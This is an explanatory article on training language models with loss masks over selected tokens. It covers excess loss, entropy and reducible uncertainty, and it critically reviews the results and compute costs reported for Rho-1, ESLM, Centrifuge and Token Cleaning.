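# Training language models on selected tokens: excess loss, entropy and where the learning signal lies

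## What it means to train on some tokens and not others

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a digit or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution at that position. A good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many names and pronouns after "She handed the letter to".

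Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually occur in real text. By default every token counts equally, but some researchers score each token and train on only some of them. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) kept the tokens with the highest excess loss, which is the current model's loss on a token minus a reference model's loss on it. In reinforcement learning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) updated the model only on the 20% of tokens where it was most uncertain. Both papers report that training on the selected tokens worked as well as training on all of them, or better. Whether these results show where the useful signal in a text lies depends on what the scores measure.

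### The loss and the mask

For a text of $N$ tokens, the usual training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Each term in the sum is a token loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model thought certain costs 0, one at probability 0.5 costs 0.693, and one at probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The average of these terms is the cross-entropy loss. At each training step a computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters changes the loss fastest, and moves the parameters so that the loss falls. Since the loss is an average over tokens, so is the gradient, and anyone who wants to leave out a token's contribution can simply drop its term.

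A loss mask does this. It gives each token a number $m_i$, either 0 or 1:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The selection ratio is the share of tokens with a mask value of 1. Lin and colleagues divide the summed loss by the number of kept tokens rather than the number of all tokens, so the mask shifts weight from the dropped tokens onto the kept ones. At a selection ratio of 60%, each kept token weighs about 1.67 times as much as it would in the ordinary average.

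Masking a token removes its loss but leaves it in the text. If "1962" is masked in the sentence "Maria was born in 1962, so in 1980 she turned 18", training no longer pushes the model to guess the year of birth. The model still reads that year when it predicts "18", and the loss on "18" still teaches it to use the year. In the fine-tuning method described in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), only the selected positions contribute a direct loss, but the complete response remains available as context and the masked positions keep gradient paths from later predictions. Those paths exist because the model computes an internal representation at every position and later positions draw on it. An error at "18" therefore changes how the model represents "1962". The model also still has to process the whole text, so masking doesn't reduce the computation needed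 to read it. Deleting the year would be different, because the model could no longer use it to predict "18".

Simple masks were routine before anyone scored tokens. Models usually start with pretraining, where they learn to predict every token of a very large body of text. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but does not ensure that it follows instructions. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining but masks the prompt, so that the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users ask. The formula in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if the token belongs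 to the response and by 0 otherwise, though the model still encodes the whole conversation together. The speaker's role determines this mask in advance. Selective methods use a score instead, and most of them compute it from the token's loss or from the entropy at its position.

### Token loss and token entropy

Token entropy measures how uncertain the whole next-token distribution is. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model gives them the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_V$ at some position, the entropy there is

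$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \log p_j.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy is then 0.693 nats, and so is the loss, whichever token occurs. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.056 nats, because nearly all the probability is on one token. The loss is now 0.01 nats if the likely token occurs and 4.6 nats if the unlikely one does, which is more than eighty times the entropy.

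Entropy is the expected loss if the model's probabilities were right. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, their losses are about 0.01 and 4.6, and the entropy is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 4.6$, or about 0.056. Computing the loss requires knowing the actual next token, but computing the entropy does not. Wang and colleagues stress that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the word that appears there, so the entropy at the same word's position can be high in one sentence and low in the next. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the model draws a token.

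Loss and entropy can still agree closely when averaged over a large body of text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often tokens appear, so that, for example, tokens given a 70% chance appear 70% of the time. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show that a fully calibrated model's mean loss equals its mean entropy. They also tried to recalibrate 45 public model checkpoints and lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that pretrained models come close to full calibration. But the two measures can still select different individual tokens. Selecting by loss picks tokens that appeared despite being given a 1% chance, while selecting by entropy skips these when the model was confident in another token and picks tokens where the model was evenly split between options.

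### Uncertainty that training can remove

Neither measure tells whether the model could do better. For that one has to compare the model's distribution $q$ with the true distribution $p$, the frequencies with which tokens really follow a given context. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the true distribution. It remains no matter how good the model becomes, and researchers call it irreducible or aleatoric uncertainty. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. This is the reducible part. For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues identify it with epistemic uncertainty, which is information in the context that the model fails to capture.

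The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further context or training data can support a better prediction than 50%. By the formula, a model that predicts heads with probability 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.204 nats. Training can remove 0.511 of that by teaching the model that the coin is fair, but it cannot remove the remaining 0.693. Ordinary text also contains many things that are hard to predict, such as the name of a minor character on first mention, a serial number or the winner of a raffle.

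The instruction to "train on the hard tokens" is ambiguous. "Hard" can mean high loss or high entropy, and in either case training may or may not make the tokens easier to predict.

| What comes next in the text | Token loss | Token entropy | Can more training lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending of a familiar word | low | low | hardly, the model already knows it |
| The name of a raffle winner | high | high | no, short of memorising this text |
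| A step in a kind of proof the model has yet to learn | high | high | yes |
| A misprint in a well-known phrase | high | low | no, short of memorising this text |
| A fact the model has learned wrongly | high | low | yes |

Loss and entropy cannot distinguish the raffle winner from the proof step, or the misprint from the wrongly learned fact. In experiments on a set of instruction examples, though, *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that reducible uncertainty correlates more with token loss than with entropy, and irreducible uncertainty more with entropy than with loss. These correlations are weak evidence about any single token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall word frequencies would be perfectly calibrated. Its entropy would be high everywhere, yet much of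 that uncertainty would disappear once it learned to use the context.

Since nobody can observe the true distribution behind one token in one text, researchers use a second model for comparison. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), a small model's uncertainty about a token counts as reducible if a much larger model is confident there. If the large model is also unsure, the uncertainty is labelled only "aleatoric-like", because the large model may be missing something it could have learned. Reducibility also depends on the setting, and *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that one can speak of it only once the data and the model are fixed. For example, a raffle winner's name is unpredictable from the previous sentence alone but quite predictable if the article's headline is in the context.

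### From whole examples to tokens

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) had already used the same idea to choose whole training examples in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. They worked mostly on image classification, where an example is an image $x$ with a label $y$. At each step, their program draws a large batch, scores every example in it and trains on the top tenth. The aim is to choose the examples that most improve the model on a holdout set, which is data kept apart from the training set.

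Write $D$ for the data the model has trained on so far and $H$ for the holdout set, with inputs $x_H$ and labels $y_H$. The best candidate is the one that, once added to $D$, makes the holdout labels most probable. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule rewrites the quantity:

$$\log p(y_H \mid x_H; D, (x,y)) = \log p(y \mid x; D, H) + \log p(y_H \mid x_H; D) - \log p(y \mid x; D).$$

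This step assumes that an input without its label carries no information about other labels. The middle term on the right is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. A log-probability with its sign reversed is a loss, so what remains is the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss of a model that has also seen the holdout set. Keeping that other model up to date is expensive, and Mindermann and colleagues replace it with one trained on the holdout set alone:

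$$\text{reducible holdout loss} = L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; H].$$

Examples score high when the current model gets them wrong and a holdout model, trained on other data, gets them right. An example the current model already knows scores low because its current loss is low. A mislabelled image has a high current loss, but the holdout model cannot predict the wrong label either, so subtracting the holdout model's loss leaves a low score. Unusual images of a kind that is rare in the holdout set score low for the same reason.

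The derivation holds for exact Bayesian inference, which no one can carry out on a neural network. On an easy dataset of handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared their practical score with the closest version of the exact rule they could compute, and the rank correlation was 0.51 with all the approximations in place. The case for the score therefore rests mainly on experiments. On the clean CIFAR-10 image set, selecting examples by high loss reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for random order. When the experimenters gave 10% of the examples random labels, selection by high loss fell to 28%, while random order reached 85% and reducible holdout loss 91%. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million clothing images from the web, many of them mislabeled, training with reducible holdout loss took 18 times fewer steps than with random order and ended about 2 percentage points more accurate.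 Total computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, because scoring the examples also takes computation.

The extra computation mattered more when other researchers tried the method on language models. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), 24 hours of pretraining with reducible holdout loss ended at a validation loss of 2.16, worse than the 2.10 of ordinary training. The method did better, with 2.19 against 2.21, only in a comparison that ignored all the computation used for selection.

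Those runs still kept or discarded whole examples, which is awkward for text because a single passage contains hundreds of separate predictions and can include both a sound mathematical argument and a garbled page number. Lin and colleagues applied the subtraction to individual tokens, so that a loss mask could drop the page number and keep the argument. They had also tracked token losses during ordinary training on mathematical web pages and found that the loss stayed high throughout for 11% of tokens, which they thought was likely due to irreducible uncertainty.

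### Learning from the model's own answers

In pretraining and SFT, a human or another model has written the text, and the loss measures how well the trained model predicts it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics or programming. In RLVR, a program checks the final answer and typically returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

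The raw reward is a poor guide to how much the model should change, since the model usually gets easy questions right. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the basic form, in which the advantage at a token is the reward for the whole text minus the reward expected from that point on. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, estimates the expected reward by having the model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.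 If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The policy-gradient update then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and $\nabla$ marks the gradient with respect to the parameters. A positive advantage makes the tokens of an answer more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. In practice, as Lambert explains, GRPO and its relatives also clip the update, which stops them from pushing a token further once its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The log-probability in the sum is the one from the cross-entropy loss, with the advantage as a weight, so a mask of zeros and ones works here exactly as it does in SFT.

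GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) interprets this as treating the entire response as a single action. If a thousand-token solution contains an error in one step, the update lowers the probability of all thousand tokens, including correct algebra and punctuation. Algorithms with a value network, an extra model that predicts the final reward from each position, can give tokens different advantages, but they require training and storing that network.

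Loss is less useful as a score when the model has sampled the tokens itself. The expected loss at each position is then just the entropy of the model's distribution, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts someone else's text. High entropy may reflect a real choice between ways of continuing, or several wordings of the same thought. Ordinary updates already give more weight to high-entropy positions. When an update raises the log-probability of a token that had probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.01 for a token at 0.99. Each near-certain token therefore contributes little, although a long answer contains a great many of them.

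## Rho-1: pretraining on tokens with high excess loss

Lin and colleagues first asked which tokens a model gets better at predicting during ordinary pretraining. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model and measured its loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how much the line rose or fell from start to finish.

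| Trajectory of the token's loss | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | moved by 0.2 or less, ended at or below the average loss | 51% |
| Fell | dropped by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rose | climbed by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stayed high | moved by 0.2 or less, ended above the average loss | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens became clearly easier to predict. Lin and colleagues regard the 51% as already learned. They also found many tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most of these came from messy text, such as strings of custom symbols, gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. Others were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks, where some fluctuation may be normal. They concluded that uniform training makes many updates on tokens that help the model little.

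The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because "low" here means no higher than the final model's average loss, and some of the 51% of tokens may still have had room to improve. A token's loss can also stay low while the model trains on everything, then rise once training leaves that token out. When Lin and colleagues later trained only on selected tokens, the loss on the unselected ones rose significantly, so at least some of the updates that seemed to have no effect were probably maintaining what the model already knew.

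### Three steps and a ranking

Selective language modelling (SLM), the method that Lin and colleagues built on this analysis, has three steps. A developer first trains a reference model, with the ordinary loss, on a small body of text chosen for its quality. The reference model then reads the whole pretraining corpus, and the developer records its loss on every token. Finally, the developer trains the actual model on the corpus and computes the excess loss of each token along the way:

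$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss of the model in its current state and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ the loss of the reference model. A program ranks the tokens of each batch by this number and applies the training loss to the top $k\%$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLM}} = -\frac{1}{N \cdot k\%}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{k\%}(x_i)\,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

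This is an ordinary masked loss whose mask $I_{k\%}(x_i)$ is 1 for tokens in the top $k\%$ and 0 for all others.

Take five tokens from a forum post about calculus. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2x", after "the derivative of x² is" | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| "Therefore", at the start of a sentence | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
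| The name of the person posting | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| The ending of the word "equation" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The last digit of the time of posting | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

At a selection ratio of 60%, three of the five tokens stay in the loss: "2x", "Therefore" and the name. The SLM loss is (2.5 + 1.8 + 6.0) / 3, or 3.43, while the ordinary loss over all five would be 2.51. Selection drops the word ending because the model already predicts it, and the digit because the reference model can't predict it either. Ranking by excess loss can thus remove both easy and hard tokens. Ranking by current loss alone removes only the tokens with the lowest loss, so it would have kept the digit and dropped "Therefore".

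The method selects a fixed share of tokens, so it includes the name, which nobody can predict but which has the third-highest excess loss. Once selected, a token trains the model as in ordinary pretraining, regardless of its excess loss. The model gave the name a probability of about 0.0025, so the gradient on its logit is close to the maximum and slightly larger than the gradient for "2x". In practice, the method ranks tokens across a batch of about a million, and how many unpredictable tokens it selects depends on whether 60% of the batch is really useful.

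The subtraction is the same as in reducible holdout loss, but the reference model learns from curated mathematics instead of a random sample of ordinary data. It therefore has low loss on tokens that are both learnable and similar to curated mathematics. A line of chess notation might get a low score even though it follows learnable rules.

In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues started the reference model and the trained model from the same base model. At the very first step, therefore, the current loss is the base model's loss, and

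$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \log P_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The score initially measures how much training on the curated text raised a token's probability. SLM therefore starts by training the model on the tokens in the web corpus that the curated text made easier to predict. The ranking then changes as the current model is updated, while the reference model stays fixed.

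### Results in mathematics and on general text

For the mathematical experiments, Lin and colleagues trained their reference models for three passes over 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic data from GPT models and manually curated data. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama and Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. The selection ratio was 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, so the loss covered 9 billion and 10.5 billion tokens respectively. For the baselines, the loss covered all 15 billion tokens.

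All models then attempted problems from nine test sets, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The test sets included GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama before this training | 2.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| TinyLlama, all tokens | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama, selected tokens | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
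| Mistral-7B before this training | 41.2 | 11.6 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B, all tokens | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B, selected tokens | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

These differences are very large for a change in the loss mask. On GSM8K and MATH, the selective models reached the baselines' accuracy five to ten times faster. More passes over OpenWebMath, up to 30 billion selected tokens, raised the small model's average to 40.9. Lin and colleagues also compare the large model with DeepSeekMath-7B, which averaged 68.4 after training on 500 billion mathematical tokens. That comparison makes selection look a little better than it is, because Mistral already averaged 52.0 before training on any of the 15 billion tokens.

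The gains are uneven across benchmarks. In the small model, selection added 27.5 points on SVAMP and 32.1 on MAWPS, both sets of short word problems, but only 1.7 on the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The set of SAT questions has only 32 items, so the small model's 3.1-point gain on it represents one more correct answer, and the large model's 18.8-point gain represents six.

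Lin and colleagues chose the selection ratio by training the small model on 5 billion tokens at several ratios, and found that about 60% worked best. They describe the choice as heuristic. No theory predicts the figure, and the best value should depend on how much of a corpus the model already predicts well and how much is noise.

The larger, general experiment continued training TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and OpenWebMath in a 6:3:1 ratio, most of which were already in its training data. The reference model was trained on 1.9 billion tokens of open instruction data, including Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5. Compared with ordinary continued training, token selection raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points, and scores in code and mathematics by more than 10 points.

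Lin and colleagues found that most of the selected tokens in samples from OpenWebMath belonged to the mathematical content of the page. Across five checkpoints, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose as the loss on selected tokens fell and as the loss on unselected tokens rose. They take this to mean that training on unselected tokens can harm performance. But the checkpoints come from one training run, in which selection lowered the loss on selected tokens and let the loss on unselected tokens rise while accuracy improved. Any two quantities that change steadily during a run will correlate. Showing harm would require training on the unselected tokens and finding that accuracy falls.

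### How much comes from the reference data

The selective models had an advantage over the baselines besides the mask. Their reference models were trained on 0.5 billion tokens of curated mathematics, which the baselines had no access to. The selective models weren't trained on this text directly, but the reference models' losses helped determine which tokens they were trained on. Some of the gain may come from token selection itself, and some from the indirect influence of the curated text.

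A baseline trained on OpenWebMath plus the curated tokens would help to tell these apart, as would the reference model's own scores on the nine tests, but the main results table includes neither. One of the supporting measurements has the same problem. Lin and colleagues track the loss on MetaMath, a set of synthetic mathematics problems, to show that selection helps with downstream tasks, but they also name MetaMath as a source of the synthetic part of the reference data. It is unsurprising that a model gets better at predicting MetaMath when its training tokens are chosen using a reference model trained on such data.

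Their self-reference experiment comes closer to a test. They assumed that no curated data existed and used the baseline itself, the TinyLlama trained on all of OpenWebMath, as the reference model. Instead of excess loss, they scored tokens by either the reference model's loss on the token or the entropy of its next-token distribution, and kept the tokens with the *lowest* scores. They reasoned that if a model is still uncertain about a token after training on the corpus, another round of training is unlikely to teach it that token. On the calculus post, the reference-loss score would keep the word ending, "2x" and "Therefore". The entropy rule is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues use in reinforcement learning, which keeps the positions with the highest entropy.

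| Reference model | How tokens were chosen | Tokens kept | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all tokens | 100% | 21.5 |
| trained on OpenWebMath | low reference loss | 70% | 23.9 |
| trained on OpenWebMath | low reference entropy | 70% | 23.0 |
| trained on OpenWebMath | both low | 60% | 24.8 |
| trained on curated mathematics | high excess loss | 60% | 44.1 |

The last row averages the main experiment's scores over the same six tests. Token selection gained 22.6 points with curated data and 3.3 without it, about a seventh as much.

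The 3.3-point gain comes from the best of the 21 combinations of score and ratio that Lin and colleagues tried, which averaged 24.8. Nineteen of the 21 beat the baseline. The two that did not were the ones that kept only half of the tokens by a single score, which suggests that the mask was by then removing useful text. The effect carried over to Proof-Pile-2, a larger collection of 55 billion tokens that includes OpenWebMath, where selection with the same reference model raised the average from 24.7 to 26.5 with 30% fewer tokens in the loss. Dropping the tokens that a trained model finds hardest to predict seems to help a little.

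Lin and colleagues designed this experiment around the hypothesis that filtering out noisy tokens matters more than matching a desired distribution. Their results suggest the opposite for the large gains. But the experiment changed both the reference data and the score, so it can't separate their effects. Selecting tokens by low reference loss keeps those the model already predicts well, like the ending of "equation", which excess loss would have removed. The proper control would keep excess loss as the score and use a reference model trained without curated data.

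Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) ran something close to that control in *ESLM*, while testing a method of their own. They pretrained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on a 6-billion-token mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. Because a high-quality reference model is expensive to make, their version of Rho-1 used a GPT-2 model of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the same mixture. All methods had the same computing budget, which for Rho-1 included running the reference model.

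| Model size and text mixture | Ordinary training | Rho-1 without curated data |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, equal weights | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 124 million parameters, DoReMi weights | 39.6 | 39.1 |
| 350 million parameters, equal weights | 42.8 | 42.9 |

The figures are average scores on nine general benchmarks, and DoReMi is a method that sets the share of each kind of text in the mixture. Excess loss made no visible difference. This fits the view that the curated data produced most of the original gain, but it isn't decisive. Models this small score close to guessing on several of the benchmarks. These were also trained from scratch rather than from a competent base model, and there is less to gain from selecting for relevance in a general corpus than in a mathematical one.

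Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the baselines and the selective models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, many of them partly written as programs, and tested them again. The baselines largely caught up, as we would expect if they had mainly lacked good worked examples.

| Gain from selection, in points | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 23.4 | 8.0 |
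| TinyLlama, MATH | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.8 | 3.4 |

The test format differs between the two columns because the fine-tuned models could run code, and strong fine-tuning tends to shrink any difference between base models. After fine-tuning, a gain of 2 to 8 points remains on these two tests, which is worthwhile but much smaller than the headline gains.

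The curated data alone do not account for the gains either. Lin and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B, another open model, on 15 billion tokens scored by a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model. Its average on nine tests rose from 43.5 to 44.4, while Mistral's rose by 10.4 points with a reference model of Mistral's own size. A small reference model fails at steps that a large model could learn, and its high loss on those steps lowers their excess loss. The base models also differ, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the reference model's size.

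An independent group has partly reproduced the main effect. In *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) again trained TinyLlama on OpenWebMath, dropping half of the tokens and using a reference model trained on a similar mix of synthetic and curated mathematics. The average across nine tests was 27.3, against 17.8 for ordinary training and 13.7 for TinyLlama before this training. The gain of 9.5 points over ordinary training is clear but well below the original 16.5. GSM8K rose from 3.6 to 11.8 and MAWPS from 36.2 to 62.8, while MMLU fell from 21.7 to 18.7. These results confirm that selecting tokens by excess loss against a reference model trained on mathematics improves performance on word problems. They can't separate the effect of selection from that of the reference data, because the reference data were again curated.

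Lin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the method could also help with alignment. A reference model trained to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness might select the tokens from which a base model learns those qualities during pretraining. This depends on whether the reference data strongly influence the base model through the mask, and the mathematical experiments give some reason to expect that they would. Anyone trying it would need to monitor the rising loss on unselected tokens. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this rise, but they tested mostly mathematics, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens. They also concede that very large models may learn to focus on useful text without token selection.

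### Keeping the hard tokens

Efficient Selective Language Modeling (ESLM), the method Bal and colleagues tested, uses no reference model. It scores text by the loss or entropy of the model being trained and keeps the text with high scores. To save compute, each step starts by running only the model's first layer or first few layers on the batch. ESLM averages the resulting scores over each sequence and discards the sequences with the lowest averages. The full model then processes the remaining sequences, and the loss mask excludes the tokens with the lowest individual scores.

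The parameter $\alpha$ sets the share dropped at each stage. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about 90% of the sequences are kept, and about 90% of the tokens within them, so about 81% of the original tokens count in the loss. Bal and colleagues tried values up to 0.5 and recommend 0.1 to 0.2, because higher values save more computation but waste too much of the data.

The argument for keeping the hard tokens comes from risk theory. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the threshold that only the worst $1 - \alpha$ of cases exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average over those cases. When ESLM scores tokens by their loss, it minimises the conditional value-at-risk of that loss. This is like training against an adversary who always picks the model's worst tokens, so the model must improve on them. For the entropy version, Bal and colleagues claim only that training concentrates on what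 the model is unsure about.

In natural text, such an adversary would select many names and serial numbers. On the calculus post, ESLM with $\alpha = 0.2$ would drop the ending of "equation" and train on everything else, including the name and the digit. The self-reference score of Lin and colleagues would rank the word ending highest and the name lowest. ESLM can therefore treat a token as high-risk and informative when the self-reference score treats it as noise. Bal and colleagues offer the worst-case picture as an interpretation and do not claim a formal guarantee of robustness.

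ESLM nonetheless did no visible harm to the models. It reached the same validation loss as ordinary training with less arithmetic, up to 22.5% less in a model with 350 million parameters. In the smallest model, the version that scores tokens by loss averaged 39.4 on the nine benchmarks and the version that scores them by entropy averaged 39.0, against 38.5 for ordinary training. Bal and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but that is hard to accept, and the saving in arithmetic is better supported. The standard errors they report for each test imply a standard error of about 0.6 points on each average, if the tests are independent. They also took each method's best score on each test during training.

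Keeping the noise may do so little harm in ESLM because the method keeps around four fifths of the text. The tokens it drops are those the model already predicts with near certainty, and these contribute little gradient anyway. In the experiment by Mindermann and colleagues where selection by high loss collapsed under wrong labels, the model trained on only the tenth of examples with the highest loss, so mislabelled images could crowd out good ones. Bal and colleagues even report that ESLM is more robust to label noise than ordinary training.

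The two methods therefore disagree less than they seem to. The self-reference experiment removed the 30% to 40% of tokens that were hardest for a trained model, while ESLM removed roughly the easiest 10% to 30%, and each reported a modest benefit. Both results can hold if the most useful tokens are those of intermediate difficulty, which the model gets wrong but could learn to predict. Excess loss is meant to select these tokens, although it requires a second model. Neither set of experiments compared removing the hardest tokens with removing the easiest on the same corpus and model, so how much each matters is unknown.

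### What selection costs

Training on only 60% of the tokens saves almost no computation. Chai and colleagues estimate that masking 40% of the tokens shortens TinyLlama's training by 1.2%.

Masking tokens saves computation only at the start of the backward pass, which computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first. The forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, is unchanged because masked tokens remain as context. The backward pass starts with zeros at the masked positions, so the output layer needs less computation. But when the backward pass reaches an attention layer, the gradient of each kept token flows into all the earlier positions that the token drew on, masked or not. Below that layer, no zeros remain, and the computation is the same as in ordinary training.

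To save more, Chai and colleagues built a system called Centrifuge that cuts these connections. An attention layer compares each position's query with the keys of earlier positions to determine how much of their values that position takes in. Centrifuge computes the query gradients for the kept tokens exactly, using the keys and values of all tokens. It discards the gradients that would flow into the keys and values of masked tokens, so the gradients at masked positions stay at zero through every layer.

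This changes what the model learns as well as how fast. In the sentence about Maria, the model would still read her masked year of birth when it predicts "18", but an error at "18" would no longer change the computation at the year's position. In tests by Chai and colleagues, the training loss followed the same course as with a plain mask. A cruder version that also removed the masked keys and values from the query gradient calculation failed to converge.

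Standard software for matrices with many zeros is faster than ordinary multiplication only when more than 95% of the entries are zero, and at 40% it was ten times slower. Centrifuge therefore removes the rows that contain only zeros and multiplies smaller, full matrices. With half of the tokens masked, total training time fell by 17.9% to 34.7% across eight set-ups, with models from 1.1 to 40 billion parameters.

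These timings leave out the reference model. Chai and colleagues give it the same architecture as the trained model, so scoring a token takes about as long as one forward pass. For TinyLlama, a million tokens took 79.6 seconds with ordinary training and 60.4 seconds with Centrifuge, and a forward pass took 24.6 seconds. Scoring and training with Centrifuge would therefore take 85 seconds, longer than ordinary training. With scoring included, Centrifuge would be slower in seven of the eight set-ups and save time only for the 14-billion-parameter model. Scoring would add less time if the reference model were smaller, or if the developer stored its losses and used them for several passes over the corpus.

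Lin and colleagues write that selection adds no computation during pretraining, but this is true only once the reference losses have been computed. The forward pass takes about a third of training time, so in their experiment, running a reference model of equal size over 15 billion tokens takes about as much computation as training on 5 billion. Training the reference model for three passes over 0.5 billion tokens adds the equivalent of another 1.5 billion. Together, these steps add roughly 43% to the baseline's computation.

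An extra 43% is worthwhile if a model reaches the same accuracy five to ten times sooner, as the mathematical models did. The trade-off looks worse without curated data. Bal and colleagues timed how long their smallest models took to reach the same validation loss. Ordinary training needed 5.3 hours, ESLM 9.9 hours with loss as the score and 11.7 with entropy, and Rho-1 17.9 hours. This comparison puts Rho-1 at a disadvantage, since excess loss is meant to improve some tokens at the expense of others and validation loss averages over all of them. ESLM was slower than ordinary training even though it performed fewer operations. Bal and colleagues attribute this to hardware that handles irregular computations badly, citing lower processor use. But average use fell only from 96% to between 91% and 93%, which is far too little to explain a doubling of the time.

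## Choosing tokens in instruction and reasoning examples

Token selection takes less compute to try in SFT than in pretraining, because the data consist of thousands of examples instead of billions of tokens. The task is also narrower, because someone has already picked each response as worth imitating and a score only has to sort the tokens within it. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, argue that even high-quality responses contain phrases unrelated to the task, and that further training on these phrases may help little or even make the model worse.

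### Token Cleaning

Pang and colleagues score each token by how much updating the model changes the token's loss. They fine-tune the base model on a small set of good examples, computing the loss on every response token, and use the result as a reference model. The score is the excess loss from Rho-1, except that the fixed base model replaces the model being trained, so all the scores can be computed in one pass over the data.

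*Token Cleaning* used a pool of 50,000 examples, which an earlier filter had chosen using quality ratings from language models. By default, the mask keeps the 60% of response tokens with the highest scores. The method ranks tokens across the whole pool, so one response may keep nearly all of its tokens and another very few.

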